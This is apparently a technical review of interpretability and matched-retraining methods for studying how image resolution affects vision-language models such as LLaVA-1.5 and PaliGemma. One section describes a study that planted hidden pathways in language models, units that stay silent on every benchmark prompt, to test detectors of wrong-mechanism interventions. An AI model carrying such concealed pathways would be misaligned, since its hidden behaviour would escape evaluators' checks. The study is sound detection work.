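Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In one of their examples, a small circuit adds the outputs of three units, and a positive total means class A. Natural A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, and B inputs activate none. Patching a B activation by adding the average difference between A and B activations changes the decision to A. But for one of the two B inputs, the patch activates only unit 3, which no natural input activates. The output alone would suggest that the patch had activated the normal mechanism.

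Grant and colleagues then moved the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations, and the effect disappeared. They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. But calculating from the circuit's weights shows that this point lies midway between the two A activations and scores zero, so the circuit doesn't class it as A either. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, which is a problem for any method that averages visual tokens.

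A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, the altered activation produces class A until a context value exceeds 0.75, then produces a third class, C. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 produces C.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural ones that encode the desired values. In a synthetic test, this reduced the distance to the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, while the interventions still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and it doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It requires a trainable intervention, so it can't be added to a patch that copies activations unchanged.

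### A test with planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by planting hidden pathways in four text-only language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit fires only if its input exceeds the highest value seen on any benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". If a successful intervention failed once they switched the planted units off, it had used the wrong mechanism.

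Their detection method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention. It records the range of each later neuron in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeats the intervention with every neuron held within its range. With $LD$ as the model's preference for one answer over the other and $LD_\Pi$ as the preference under these limits,

$$HPC = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_\Pi))}{\text{median}\,|LD_{\text{natural}}|}$$

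Suppose a typical natural preference is 4 and an intervention produces a preference of 5. If the limits reduce the intervention's preference to 0.5, HPC is (5 − 0.5)/4, or about 1.1, so unnatural activity contributed more than the size of a typical natural preference.

The table shows how well three detectors picked out wrong-mechanism successes among all successes, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). "Visible" pathways push at least some neurons outside their natural range. "In-range" pathways keep every neuron within its range, so that only the combination is unnatural. The distance measure, which Grant and colleagues also used, uses only the patched activation. The last column gives results for a version of HPC that first moves later activations towards similar natural ones.

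| Model and task | Distance, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, he/she | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
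| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance was often worse than chance, meaning the wrong-mechanism successes looked more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. HPC did well on visible pathways, but they regard these as a sanity check because HPC tests for this kind of activity. The in-range pathways are the harder test, and no detector worked reliably on them in Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task.

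Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially prone to the problem. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural later activity cut that share from nearly all to under 5 percent. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92 percent of its remaining successes on that task still used visible planted pathways, even with the penalty.

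The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. No successful full activation patch depended on out-of-range activity by more than the size of a normal preference, and at most 0.8 percent of successes with the other standard methods did. However, the check detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range pathways, so it can't rule out the latter. It also covered only feed-forward neurons at the last text position, so in a VLM it would miss a hidden route through attention or the image tokens.

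### What a resize adds

None of these experiments resized an image, so applying their results to resolution is an extrapolation. In an ordinary patching study, both runs are natural and only their mixture may be unnatural. But when LLaVA-1.5 processes a 448-pixel image, its activations may be unusual even before patching, and HPC would then reflect both the resize and the patch. To separate the two effects, one could compute HPC for the unpatched 448-pixel run, using ranges from 336-pixel runs, and then measure how much the patch adds.

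Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give another reason for caution. They show that noising measures a component's own effect plus an interaction with the rest of the model:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the two runs in the component, $\delta_B$ is the difference in the activations that bypass it, and the last term measures the curvature of the later layers. When two prompts differed in one word, noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.10 in one model. Resizing an image changes nearly every activation, so the interaction between a 336-pixel run and a 448-pixel run could be large.

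### Matching 576 tokens to 1,024

Patching between the two sizes also requires deciding which token replaces which. Three methods are available, but no published study seems to have validated any of them for this purpose.

Pooling averages the 32×32 grid down to 24×24, so each old patch spans one and a third new patches in each direction. Within every group of three old rows, the outer two each combine two new rows with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the middle one uses 0.5 and 0.5. Columns work the same way, so each pooled token is a weighted average of four new tokens. If those four vectors have equal lengths and a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5 (an assumed figure), the average is 17 to 21 percent shorter than any of them.

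Pooling is valid only if later layers process the average of several vectors as they would a single vector for the whole area. This is a reasonable assumption for Gemma 3, which normally averages a 64×64 grid of patches down to 16×16, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. LLaVA-1.5 was not trained with pooled tokens. An experimenter can estimate the harm from pooling by stretching the 336-pixel tokens to a 32×32 grid, pooling them back to the original grid and patching them into the run they came from. If the answer changes, the averaging caused it. Comparing 336 with 672 pixels is simpler because each old patch matches exactly four new ones.

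**Coordinate matching** copies the token whose centre is closest to the same point in the picture. When the outer edges of the two grids are lined up, old rows 0, 1 and 2 fall at 0.17, 1.5 and 2.83 in the new grid, and the pattern repeats. Every third old row is therefore equally close to two new rows, and the same is true of columns. Only 256 of the 576 old tokens have a single closest match, and that match covers only 56 percent of the old patch's area. The method avoids averages, but it relies on a token for part of an area being able to stand in for one that covers all of it.

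Coordinates are more useful for choosing a region than for pairing tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches the visual tokens that cover a selected part of a chart, and *SAGE* (2026) fits a region mask to each model's own token grid. A resolution study could mark the bottom line of the notice, find the tokens that cover it at each size, and patch only between images of the same size, so that no token has to replace one from another grid. If the line runs the full width of the image, it takes up one row of 24 tokens at 336 pixels and two rows totalling 64 tokens at 448.

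Patching only text positions avoids the mismatch in token count because the question has the same number of tokens at both image sizes. If an experimenter copies the text activations from the 336-pixel run into the 448-pixel run at layer 12, the later layers process 336-pixel text activations alongside 448-pixel image tokens. If this corrects the answer, the problem probably arose before layer 12, but the patch doesn't show whether it began in the encoder, the connector or the early layers of the language model. Patching near the last layer shows little because the text activations already contain the answer.

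The method also assumes that the copied activations work when the question starts 448 tokens later. A narrower version copies activations only at the last text position, as *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does between two prompts about the same image. This version also assumes that the relevant information has already reached that position.

### An order for the checks

The experimenter first compares activations at the new size with those at the training resolution. They can compare text positions directly at each layer, and image tokens as two sets of vectors. The difference between two random samples of 336-pixel runs provides a baseline. A large shift at 448 pixels is a warning, but given Liu and Chen's results, a small shift doesn't show that a later patch works through the normal mechanism.

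The next step is to confirm the circuit, the group of components that produces the behaviour, at 336 pixels. Suppose two notices are identical except that one ends "Closed Monday" and the other "Closed Sunday". Copying the tokens for the last line from the Monday run into the Sunday run should change the answer to Monday. Bhutani and colleagues also recommend checking that restoring the full clean state at the first layer reproduces the clean answer, and that setting the chosen activations to zero changes at least one answer. If the method fails at 336 pixels, a failure at 448 is not evidence about the effect of resolution.

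As a non-target control, the experimenter then patches equally many tokens from another part of the image, as Lin and colleagues did with attention knockout in LLaVA-NeXT, and subtracts the effect. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. The study mirrored the encoder's horizontal position codes in three VLMs without changing the pixels. On 84.3 to 93.2 percent of left-right questions, the answer matched the one for a flipped image. But with only two possible answers, any disruption can look like a successful flip. Random shuffles of the codes changed many answers even when they kept the two objects in order. Shuffles that reversed the order changed the answer more often, by 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points, which is better evidence that the models use the codes to tell left from right.

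Finally, the experimenter repeats the whole test with both notices at 448 pixels. The strength of the model's preferences may differ between sizes, so *Inside VLM Chart Reading*'s normalised recovery is a better measure than the raw change:

$$R = \frac{M_p - M_c}{M_o - M_c}$$

$M$ is the model's preference for "Monday" over "Sunday" in the Monday run ($o$), the Sunday run ($c$) and the patched run ($p$). If the three values are 6, −4 and 4 at 336 pixels and 3, −2 and 2 at 448, the raw effect halves from 8 to 4, but $R$ is 0.8 both times. The repeat should cover several layers because the point at which image tokens stop mattering can move. Bhutani and colleagues found that this point came 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier on real low-light photographs than on their clean benchmark images.

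### A failed mechanism or a different one

Suppose the patch works at 336 pixels and has little effect at 448. The usual mechanism may have failed because it received the wrong input, for example if an attention head still reads 24 tokens back in the wider grid. Or the model may be using a different mechanism, such as predicting the day from the rest of the notice. Either could make the patch ineffective, so the experimenter needs further evidence to distinguish them.

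| Test at 448 pixels | If the usual mechanism fails | If another mechanism operates |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model without a patch | The answer is often wrong | The answer may be correct |
| Give the usual circuit the input it needs, such as the right patch | The answer recovers | The answer changes little |
| Block the usual circuit | Little change, because it contributes little | Little change, because the answer doesn't depend on it |
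| Block a candidate alternative | No more effect than the control | The correct answer is lost more often than with the control |

Blocking the usual circuit can't show which of the two explanations is right. The best evidence for another mechanism is a component that is active in the unpatched 448-pixel run and that the answer depends on. The run must be unpatched because some components take over only when others stop working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues discuss a known case in GPT-2, where backup attention heads have little measurable effect until a researcher disables the main ones. Cui and colleagues cite a possible parallel in VLMs, where the language model's record of object order partly replaces the encoder's.

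If a route is active in the unpatched run at 448 pixels, these weights use it at that resolution, even if they never use it at 336. A route that appears only after patching or blocking is evidence only about the altered model.

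## Retrain at the new resolution with matched comparisons

To learn whether a model like LLaVA-1.5 would read the notice board better after training on 448-pixel images, an experimenter has to train a version on images of that size. Comparing it with the old model is a matched comparison because each model receives images of the size it was trained on. The result depends on how much of the model the experimenter retrains and whether the two models differ in anything besides resolution, such as the data or amount of training.

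### How much of the model to retrain

The lightest form of retraining updates only a few sets of parameters. Luo and colleagues tuned only the position table, the connector and the language model's LoRA adapters in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. At 448 pixels, one pass over about 665,000 examples took 24 hours on eight consumer graphics cards.

Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's weights on a particular task. Continued pretraining comes before that and resumes the model's general training at the new resolution. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) did both in *PaliGemma*, which introduces a Google VLM of the same name with just under three billion parameters. They first trained the model on a billion examples at 224 pixels, then on 50 million at 448 and another 10 million at 896, and saved a checkpoint, or set of weights, at each size. They then fine-tuned copies of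 these checkpoints on more than 30 benchmarks, usually one at a time.

Even a VLM trained "from scratch" usually starts from an existing encoder and language model, so this approach may not avoid weights that have already adapted to another resolution. PaliGemma's encoder was trained on 40 billion image-text pairs before it became part of the VLM, and resetting any part of the model to untrained weights dramatically lowered the scores. A from-scratch comparison should therefore also report the resolution at which the encoder was trained.

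Fine-tuning at a new resolution can't always replace continued pretraining at that resolution. When Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned the 224-pixel checkpoint on 448-pixel images, its scores improved significantly but stayed far behind those of the 448-pixel checkpoint. Continued pretraining at 448 pixels also made the model a worse starting point for work at 224 pixels. When fine-tuned at 224, the 448-pixel checkpoint did significantly worse than the 224-pixel one, despite having more pretraining. A study that only fine-tunes may therefore underestimate what a model could gain from the new resolution.

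### Give the old resolution the same extra training

Luo and colleagues' control, a LLaVA model given extra training at 336 pixels, showed that part of the gain at 448 pixels came from extra training alone. The last column of this table excludes that part by comparing the 448-pixel model with the control, which had equal extra training. The other columns give changes from the original model's score at 336 pixels.

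| Benchmark | Resize to 448, no training | Extra training at 448 | Extra training at 336 | 448 minus 336, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | −0.71 | +1.66 | +0.80 | +0.86 |
| GQA | −0.69 | +1.89 | +1.35 | +0.54 |
| TextVQA | −1.64 | +2.00 | −0.06 | +2.06 |

Training data is one likely reason the gain shrinks on VQAv2 and GQA but not on TextVQA. Luo and colleagues note that the model had already seen images or annotations from VQAv2 and GQA in training, so more training on similar data could improve those scores at any resolution.

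The reported LLaVA scores come from only one training run per setting. PaliGemma's results give a rough idea of the noise. Over five fine-tuning runs, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points on GQA, 0.2 to 0.4 on VQAv2 and 0.2 on TextVQA. If LLaVA's scores varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on GQA and 0.3 on TextVQA. By that standard, the 2.06-point gain on TextVQA is clearly larger than the noise, while the 0.54-point gain on GQA could easily be chance. This is only a rough estimate because the models and training methods differ. Repeating the LLaVA runs with new random seeds would give a better one.

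"Equal training" can also mean equal computation instead of equal examples. Training LLaVA at 448 pixels took 48 percent longer than at 336 for the same number of examples, and that extra time could have been used to train on more examples at 336. Matching examples is the right choice for measuring what larger images add when the training examples are the same, while matching computation suits deciding how to use a fixed training budget.

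### The parameters that have to adapt

The choice of parameters affects the result even more than the extra training does. Luo and colleagues tuned different parts of LLaVA-1.5 and tested each version:

| Test size | Parts tuned | VQAv2 | GQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | None | 77.82 | 61.29 | 56.61 |
| 448 | Position table | 75.32 | 59.98 | 53.44 |
| 448 | Connector | 72.94 | 55.31 | 51.41 |
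| 448 | Connector and adapters | 79.47 | 63.41 | 58.06 |
| 448 | All three | 80.19 | 63.87 | 60.25 |
| 336 | All three | 79.33 | 63.33 | 58.19 |

When the connector and adapters were tuned but the position table stayed frozen, the model scored within 0.15 points of the equally trained 336-pixel model on all three benchmarks. The larger images helped only when the position table was trained too. This fits the suspicion that blended position vectors cause part of the loss in a plain resize, although the comparison again rests on single runs.

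The harm from tuning the position table or the connector alone may have little to do with resolution. Unlike the other versions, Luo and colleagues trained these two with the settings from LLaVA's first training stage, which has a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256 examples. They based the full recipe on the second stage, for which they list a rate of 0.0002 and batches of 128. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each training step, which can damage weights that already work. The drop may therefore come from the settings, from freezing everything else, or from both. Tuning the connector alone at 336 pixels, with the same high rate, would help separate these explanations. If the scores fell there too, the larger images would not be the cause.

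### A sweep needs the control at every size

Luo and colleagues also compared five resolutions on eight tasks. ScienceQA contains school science questions, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people.

| Task | 224 | 336 | 448 | 560 | 672 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 67.23 | 69.56 | 68.07 | 68.72 | 66.39 |
| VizWiz | 49.81 | 50.39 | 49.67 | 47.61 | 46.63 |
| VQAv2 | 77.72 | 78.53 | 80.19 | 78.71 | 78.04 |
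| GQA | 62.81 | 61.98 | 63.87 | 61.77 | 61.82 |
| TextVQA | 54.35 | 58.25 | 60.25 | 58.86 | 56.98 |
| OKVQA | 46.60 | 47.95 | 47.60 | 50.86 | 50.72 |
| MMBench | 64.86 | 64.60 | 64.18 | 67.70 | 65.72 |
| MMBench-CN | 56.19 | 58.76 | 58.16 | 61.08 | 59.54 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the best resolution depends on the task and is always 336, 448 or 560 pixels. However, the 336-pixel scores come from the original model, while all the others come from models with extra training. On GQA, the 224-pixel model scores higher than the original 336-pixel model but lower than a 336-pixel model with equal training, which scores 63.33. The best scores on ScienceQA and VizWiz come from the original 336-pixel model, so the extra training may have hurt performance on those two tasks, whatever the resolution.

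At 560 and 672 pixels, the original learning rate made the training loss explode, so Luo and colleagues halved it. They also raised the limit on sequence length. Scores on OKVQA and both versions of MMBench are highest at these two sizes. On OKVQA, the score stays between 46.60 and 47.95 up to 448 pixels, then jumps to nearly 51. Extra pixels can't supply the outside knowledge that OKVQA requires, so a plausible explanation is that the lower learning rate preserved more of the language model's knowledge. A 448-pixel run at the lower rate would test this.

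### Predict the best training resolution from a resize

Training five versions of a model to find its best resolution is expensive, so Luo and colleagues looked for a way to predict the answer from an inference-time resize. They ran LLaVA-1.5 at 336 pixels and then at 448 with a stretched position table and no training. Instead of accuracy, they measured the model's uncertainty. For each word or word fragment the model generates, it assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible choice, and the entropy of those probabilities is high when the model spreads them over many choices:

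$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

They averaged the entropy over all answers for a task $T$ to get $U_{336}(T)$ and $U_{448}(T)$. The relative change is what they call the uncertainty variance:

$$V(T) = \frac{U_{448}(T) - U_{336}(T)}{U_{336}(T)}$$

To make the measure more stable, they randomly distorted each image three times and repeated the whole procedure with three seeds. They combined $V$ with $C$, a score for how complex the task's images are, in a formula for the best resolution:

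$$\text{Reso}(T) = 336 \cdot (1 + k \cdot C(T) \cdot V(T))$$

They round the result down to the nearest size the model supports. They set the constant $k$ to 34 using three tasks, ScienceQA, VQAv2 and OKVQA, which they chose to represent low, medium and high needs. The table shows the formula applied to their measurements.

| Task | Used to fit $k$ | $V$ | $C$ | Formula (px) | Rounded down | Best in the sweep |
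|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | | 1.83% | 0.219 | 382 | 336 | 336 |
| ScienceQA | Yes | 6.47% | 0.144 | 442 | 336 | 336 |
| TextVQA | | 4.88% | 0.292 | 498 | 448 | 448 |
| VQAv2 | Yes | 5.26% | 0.302 | 518 | 448 | 448 |
| GQA | | 5.34% | 0.324 | 534 | 448 | 448 |
| OKVQA | Yes | 6.72% | 0.311 | 575 | 560 | 560 |
| MMBench-CN | | 10.45% | 0.233 | 614 | 560 | 560 |
| MMBench | | 10.79% | 0.232 | 623 | 560 | 560 |

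The formula picks the best size in all eight cases, including the five that played no part in fitting $k$. That is less impressive than it sounds. ScienceQA misses the 448-pixel threshold by only 6 pixels. It requires $k$ to be below about 35.8, and OKVQA requires it to be at least 31.9, so there was little room for error. (Any value in that range also works for the other five.)

The five remaining tasks aren't a fully independent test either. Luo and colleagues decided to multiply the two measures after looking at all eight tasks and finding that neither measure alone gave the right order. Ranking the tasks by $V$ alone misplaces only ScienceQA, so the complexity score mainly corrects that one task, which is also in the fitting set. MMBench-CN has almost the same values of $C$ and $V$ as MMBench, so it adds little independent evidence. The "best" sizes also come from the sweep above, which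 had unequal training and a changed learning rate, so a formula could match them perfectly and still fail to predict which resolution is best under equal conditions.

$V$ also varies a lot within each task, with a standard deviation across samples of 2.5 to 6 times its mean. When Luo and colleagues computed the averages from 40 percent of each dataset, the formula still gave the right size for every task in all ten attempts. With 10 percent, it did so in only half.

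Even so, the idea is useful because it connects the two experiments. If resizing makes the model much less certain on a task, training at a larger size may help on that task. The drop in accuracy doesn't work as a substitute for the drop in certainty, since TextVQA lost 1.64 points in the resize and did best at 448 pixels, while OKVQA lost only 0.57 and did best at 560. A proper test of the formula would fix $k$ in advance, predict the best size for new tasks and a new model, and then train that model several times at each size with the same settings.

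### Separate detail from sequence length

LLaVA's gain on TextVQA might come from the extra detail in a 448-pixel image or from the longer sequence of visual tokens. A longer sequence spreads each letter over more tokens and gives the model more computation per image. Beyer and colleagues separated the two with a control that Luo and colleagues did not run. They repeated the continued pretraining and fine-tuning of PaliGemma at 448 pixels, but first shrank every image to 224 pixels and then enlarged it again. The resulting model had 1,024 visual tokens per image, like the normal 448-pixel model, but only the detail of a 224-pixel image. If $B$ is its score, the total gain splits into two parts:

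$$A(448,448) - A(224,224) = \underbrace{[A(448,448) - B]}_{\text{detail}} + \underbrace{[B - A(224,224)]}_{\text{longer sequence}}$$

For tasks that benefit from resolution, Beyer and colleagues report that the added detail and the longer sequence contributed about equally to the gain, both on average and on each task. PaliGemma's DocVQA score, for example, rose from 43.7 at 224 pixels to 78.0 at 448. An even split would attribute about 17 points to each.

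When this control is applied only at inference, the blurred images may differ from those the model was trained on. Beyer and colleagues avoided that problem by training on the reduced images, much as Hooker and colleagues retrained their classifiers on masked images.

Retraining may also explain why the longer sequence contributes more of the gain here than in a fixed model, because a model that trains on enlarged images can learn to make better use of the extra tokens. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, real detail provided about two thirds of the gain from 224 to 448 pixels, and enlarging the image provided most of the rest. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and Li and colleagues also sharpened the images when they enlarged them, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

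The gain credited to the longer sequence also includes the effects of other changes. Continued pretraining gave the 448-pixel model more examples, a larger share of tasks that need high resolution, and text sequences of up to 512 tokens instead of 128. For the ablations, Beyer and colleagues shortened the initial training from a billion examples to 100 million. If they kept the next stage at its usual 50 million, it added 50 percent more training, compared with 5 percent in the full recipe. Running the same extra stage at 224 pixels, as Luo and colleagues did at 336 for LLaVA, would control for this. Extra training is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the 448-pixel checkpoint did worse than the 224-pixel one when both were run at 224 pixels.

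The experimenter could also train a model on 224-pixel pictures placed on a blank 448-pixel canvas, which adds tokens without enlarging the letters. This would show whether the longer sequence helps by adding computation or by spreading the picture over more tokens. Blank padding barely helped the model that Li and colleagues tested without retraining. If it didn't help after retraining either, the size of the letters in the token grid would be the better explanation.

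### Windows and position numbers

Beyer and colleagues also tested a simple form of tiling, which changes how the encoder receives the larger image but keeps its pixels and token count the same. They cut each 448-pixel image into four 224-pixel windows, with 1,024 tokens in all. This worked better than fine-tuning the 224-pixel checkpoint on whole 448-pixel images, but worse than using the checkpoint with continued pretraining at 448. Adding a signal that marked which window each token came from made no significant difference. Windowing sped up training by at most 5 percent, because most of the computation takes place in the language model, which receives the same number of tokens either way. It is mainly useful to people who have only a low-resolution checkpoint and can't pretrain it further.

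In the language model, the larger image occupies 1,024 positions instead of 256. Beyer and colleagues tried interpolating the position numbers used by RoPE so that the new tokens would keep the positions the model had learned for each part of the image, but they saw no benefit. The weights could apparently adapt to either numbering during continued pretraining. Unfamiliar positions may still be harmful in an inference-time resize, where the weights can't adapt. The result is also consistent with the importance of LLaVA's position table, which is part of the encoder and may not change during light retraining.

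### Data, seeds and settings

When Beyer and colleagues trained PaliGemma at 448 and 896 pixels, they kept the same set of tasks but sampled text reading, object detection and segmentation more often. Part of the gain in the matched comparison could therefore come from more practice at those tasks. To check, they repeated the higher-resolution stage with the original proportions. The new checkpoint was significantly worse on only three benchmarks: DocVQA, ChartQA and XM3600, which tests captions in many languages. The changed mixture may explain part of the gain on documents and charts, but it can't explain the general pattern. Beyer and colleagues add that the proportions might matter more for a model that people use without fine-tuning.

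Repeated runs help show which of the remaining differences are larger than random variation. Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned five times for each benchmark. They also repeated the shortened initial pretraining three times and fine-tuned each result. In both tests, the standard deviation was below 0.5 points for most tasks. TextVQA's rise from 55.5 at 224 pixels to 73.2 at 448 is far outside that range, while OKVQA's change from 63.5 to 63.2 is well within it.

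Even when scores vary little between seeds, different training settings could explain part of a gain at higher resolution. Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned on TextVQA for 5 epochs at 224 pixels and 10 at 448. On GQA, they froze the image encoder at 448 pixels but not at 224. They kept the same settings at all three resolutions for DocVQA, so its gain is easier to attribute to resolution.

Using identical settings isn't always fair, however. On a task where the model outlines a described object, two common safeguards against overfitting always hurt the 224-pixel model after 10 passes over the data and always helped the 448-pixel model after 30. Turning the safeguards on or off for both models would therefore have favoured one of them. The number of passes also differed, so resolution may not be the cause. A better rule is to give each resolution the same tuning budget, choose the best settings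 on validation data, and report what changed. If the budget allows only one search, the experimenter can run it at the old resolution, so that any bias works against the claimed gain.

### The same comparison with a new language model

Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024) took that approach in *PaliGemma 2*. They kept the encoder and the training recipe but replaced the language model with the newer Gemma 2, in three sizes. They searched for the best learning rate at 224 pixels and reused it at 448. Their results for the smallest model, with three billion parameters, replicate the original matched comparison. NLVR2 tests whether a model can tell if a statement about two photographs is true, and MaRVL tests the same skill in other languages, without separate training.

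| Benchmark | PaliGemma: 224 → 448 | Gain | PaliGemma 2: 224 → 448 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (validation) | 37.8 → 74.1 | +36.3 | 39.9 → 73.6 | +33.7 |
| ST-VQA, text in photographs (validation) | 61.6 → 79.7 | +18.1 | 61.9 → 80.5 | +18.6 |
| ChartQA, human-written questions | 40.0 → 54.2 | +14.2 | 42.0 → 54.0 | +12.0 |
| InfoVQA (validation) | 25.5 → 37.0 | +11.5 | 25.2 → 37.5 | +12.3 |
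| GQA | 65.6 → 67.0 | +1.4 | 66.2 → 68.1 | +1.9 |
| AI2D | 72.1 → 73.3 | +1.2 | 74.7 → 76.0 | +1.3 |
| OKVQA | 63.5 → 63.2 | −0.3 | 64.2 → 64.1 | −0.1 |
| NLVR2 | 90.0 → 88.9 | −1.1 | 91.4 → 91.6 | +0.2 |
| MaRVL | 80.6 → 76.8 | −3.8 | 83.5 → 82.7 | −0.8 |

The large gains on documents, charts and text in photographs are nearly the same in both generations, which is good evidence that they come from the training recipe and not from chance in one set of weights. The losses on NLVR2 and MaRVL are much less stable, so the first model's results alone are not enough to conclude that high resolution harms reasoning about pairs of photographs. Both generations use the same encoder, so the replication doesn't show how a different encoder would respond.

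Steiner and colleagues also compared two ways of using more computation. Raising the smallest model from 224 to 448 pixels takes 4.6 times as much computation, while switching to a language model with nine billion parameters at 224 pixels takes 3.7 times as much. Most tasks gained about equally from either change. Tasks involving documents, charts, screens and other text gained mainly from resolution, while AI2D, NLVR2 and captioning in many languages gained mainly from the larger language model. A matched comparison of resolutions alone would show the modest gain on AI2D, but not that a larger language model could improve it more with a similar amount of computation.

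By the same figures, each example at 448 pixels takes 4.6 times as much computation as one at 224, so training on the same number of examples can require very different amounts of computation. Training on 50 million examples at 448 pixels takes as much computation as training on 230 million at 224.

The resolution beyond which accuracy stops improving depends on the task. When Steiner and colleagues trained models to convert drawings of molecules into a text code, accuracy didn't improve beyond 448 pixels, but when they trained models to read sheet music, errors kept falling up to 896 pixels.

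### When the sequence limit changes with resolution

A training sequence has to hold both the image and the text, and its maximum length is easy to overlook in a resolution study. If $L$ is the limit and $N$ the number of visual tokens, the text can have at most $L - N$ tokens. A larger image leaves less room for text unless the experimenter raises the limit. Luo and colleagues raised it only for their two largest sizes:

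| Image size | Visual tokens | Sequence limit | Room for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 256 | 2,048 | 1,792 |
| 336 | 576 | 2,048 | 1,472 |
| 448 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 560 | 1,600 | 3,072 | 1,472 |
| 672 | 2,304 | 4,096 | 1,792 |

The 448-pixel model had the least room for text. If any training conversations were too long to fit, that model missed more of them than the others did. This would make its gains over the 336-pixel model more impressive, but it could also partly explain the jump in OKVQA score between 448 and 560 pixels. Counting the examples that exceed 1,024 text tokens would show whether the limit mattered.

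The problem may be larger for models that transcribe whole documents, because a dense page needs many visual tokens and also produces a long answer. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for this task that INF Team made by fine-tuning every part of a Qwen3.5 VLM on five million document samples. Each training sequence can hold 32,768 tokens. A page image can take up to 16,384 of them, which leaves at least 16,384 for the instruction and the transcription.

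Suppose an experimenter measures how much this model gains from its high resolution ceiling by training a second version with a ceiling of 4,096 visual tokens, and also cuts the sequence limit to 8,192 to save memory. A page that uses all the visual tokens now leaves room for only 4,096 text tokens. A large table whose transcription takes 6,000 tokens would fit in the high-resolution model's training sequence but not in the low-resolution model's. Depending on the software, the second training run would either skip that example or cut the transcription off partway. If the low-resolution model then transcribed long tables badly, the cause could be small letters, missing or truncated training examples, or both.

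Holding the sequence limit at 32,768 for both versions would avoid the missing text, but the low-resolution version could train on some long transcriptions that don't fit beside a larger image. The cleanest design gives both versions the same number of tokens for text and trains them only on samples that fit in both. The limit on answer length during evaluation also matters, because it can cut off a transcription even when the model has read the page correctly.

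The ceiling can also differ between training stages. After fine-tuning, INF Team used reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate transcriptions, and limited prompts to 8,192 tokens. The evaluation allowed images of up to 16.8 million pixels, which matches the fine-tuning ceiling of 16,384 visual tokens if each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. At that rate, an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch takes about 8,500 tokens. The page would fit easily in the fine-tuning stage, but it would slightly exceed the reinforcement learning limit if visual tokens count towards the prompt. A matched comparison therefore has to match the resolution of the last training stage as well as the first. Otherwise, the "high-resolution" model may have finished training on smaller images than those in the test.

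## Compare the mechanisms of models trained at different resolutions

Suppose versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained at 448 pixels read the notice board better than versions trained equally at 336. This matched comparison would show that training at the higher resolution improved reading, but not what changed inside the models. Equal scores wouldn't show whether the models' mechanisms were the same, either. *VLM4VLA* reports robot-control scores of 3.856, 3.832 and 3.836 for a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL trained at 224, 512 and 768 pixels. With a frozen image encoder, the score fell from 2.855 at 224 pixels to 2.715 at 768. The paper suggests that the extra frozen tokens may lead to spurious correlations, but this is a guess about the mechanism based only on scores.

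### Three explanations of a retraining gain

Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit's nodes as components such as attention heads, and its edges as connections from each component to those that use its output. LLaVA's circuit for reading "Closed Monday" might consist of a few heads that find the last line of the notice and copy its content to the position where the model answers.

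Retraining could improve the answer without changing this circuit, because 8-pixel letters give it clearer input than 6-pixel ones. It could also strengthen the circuit, for example if the same heads attend to the last line more reliably. Or a different circuit could produce the answer, with other heads or with new connections between the same ones.

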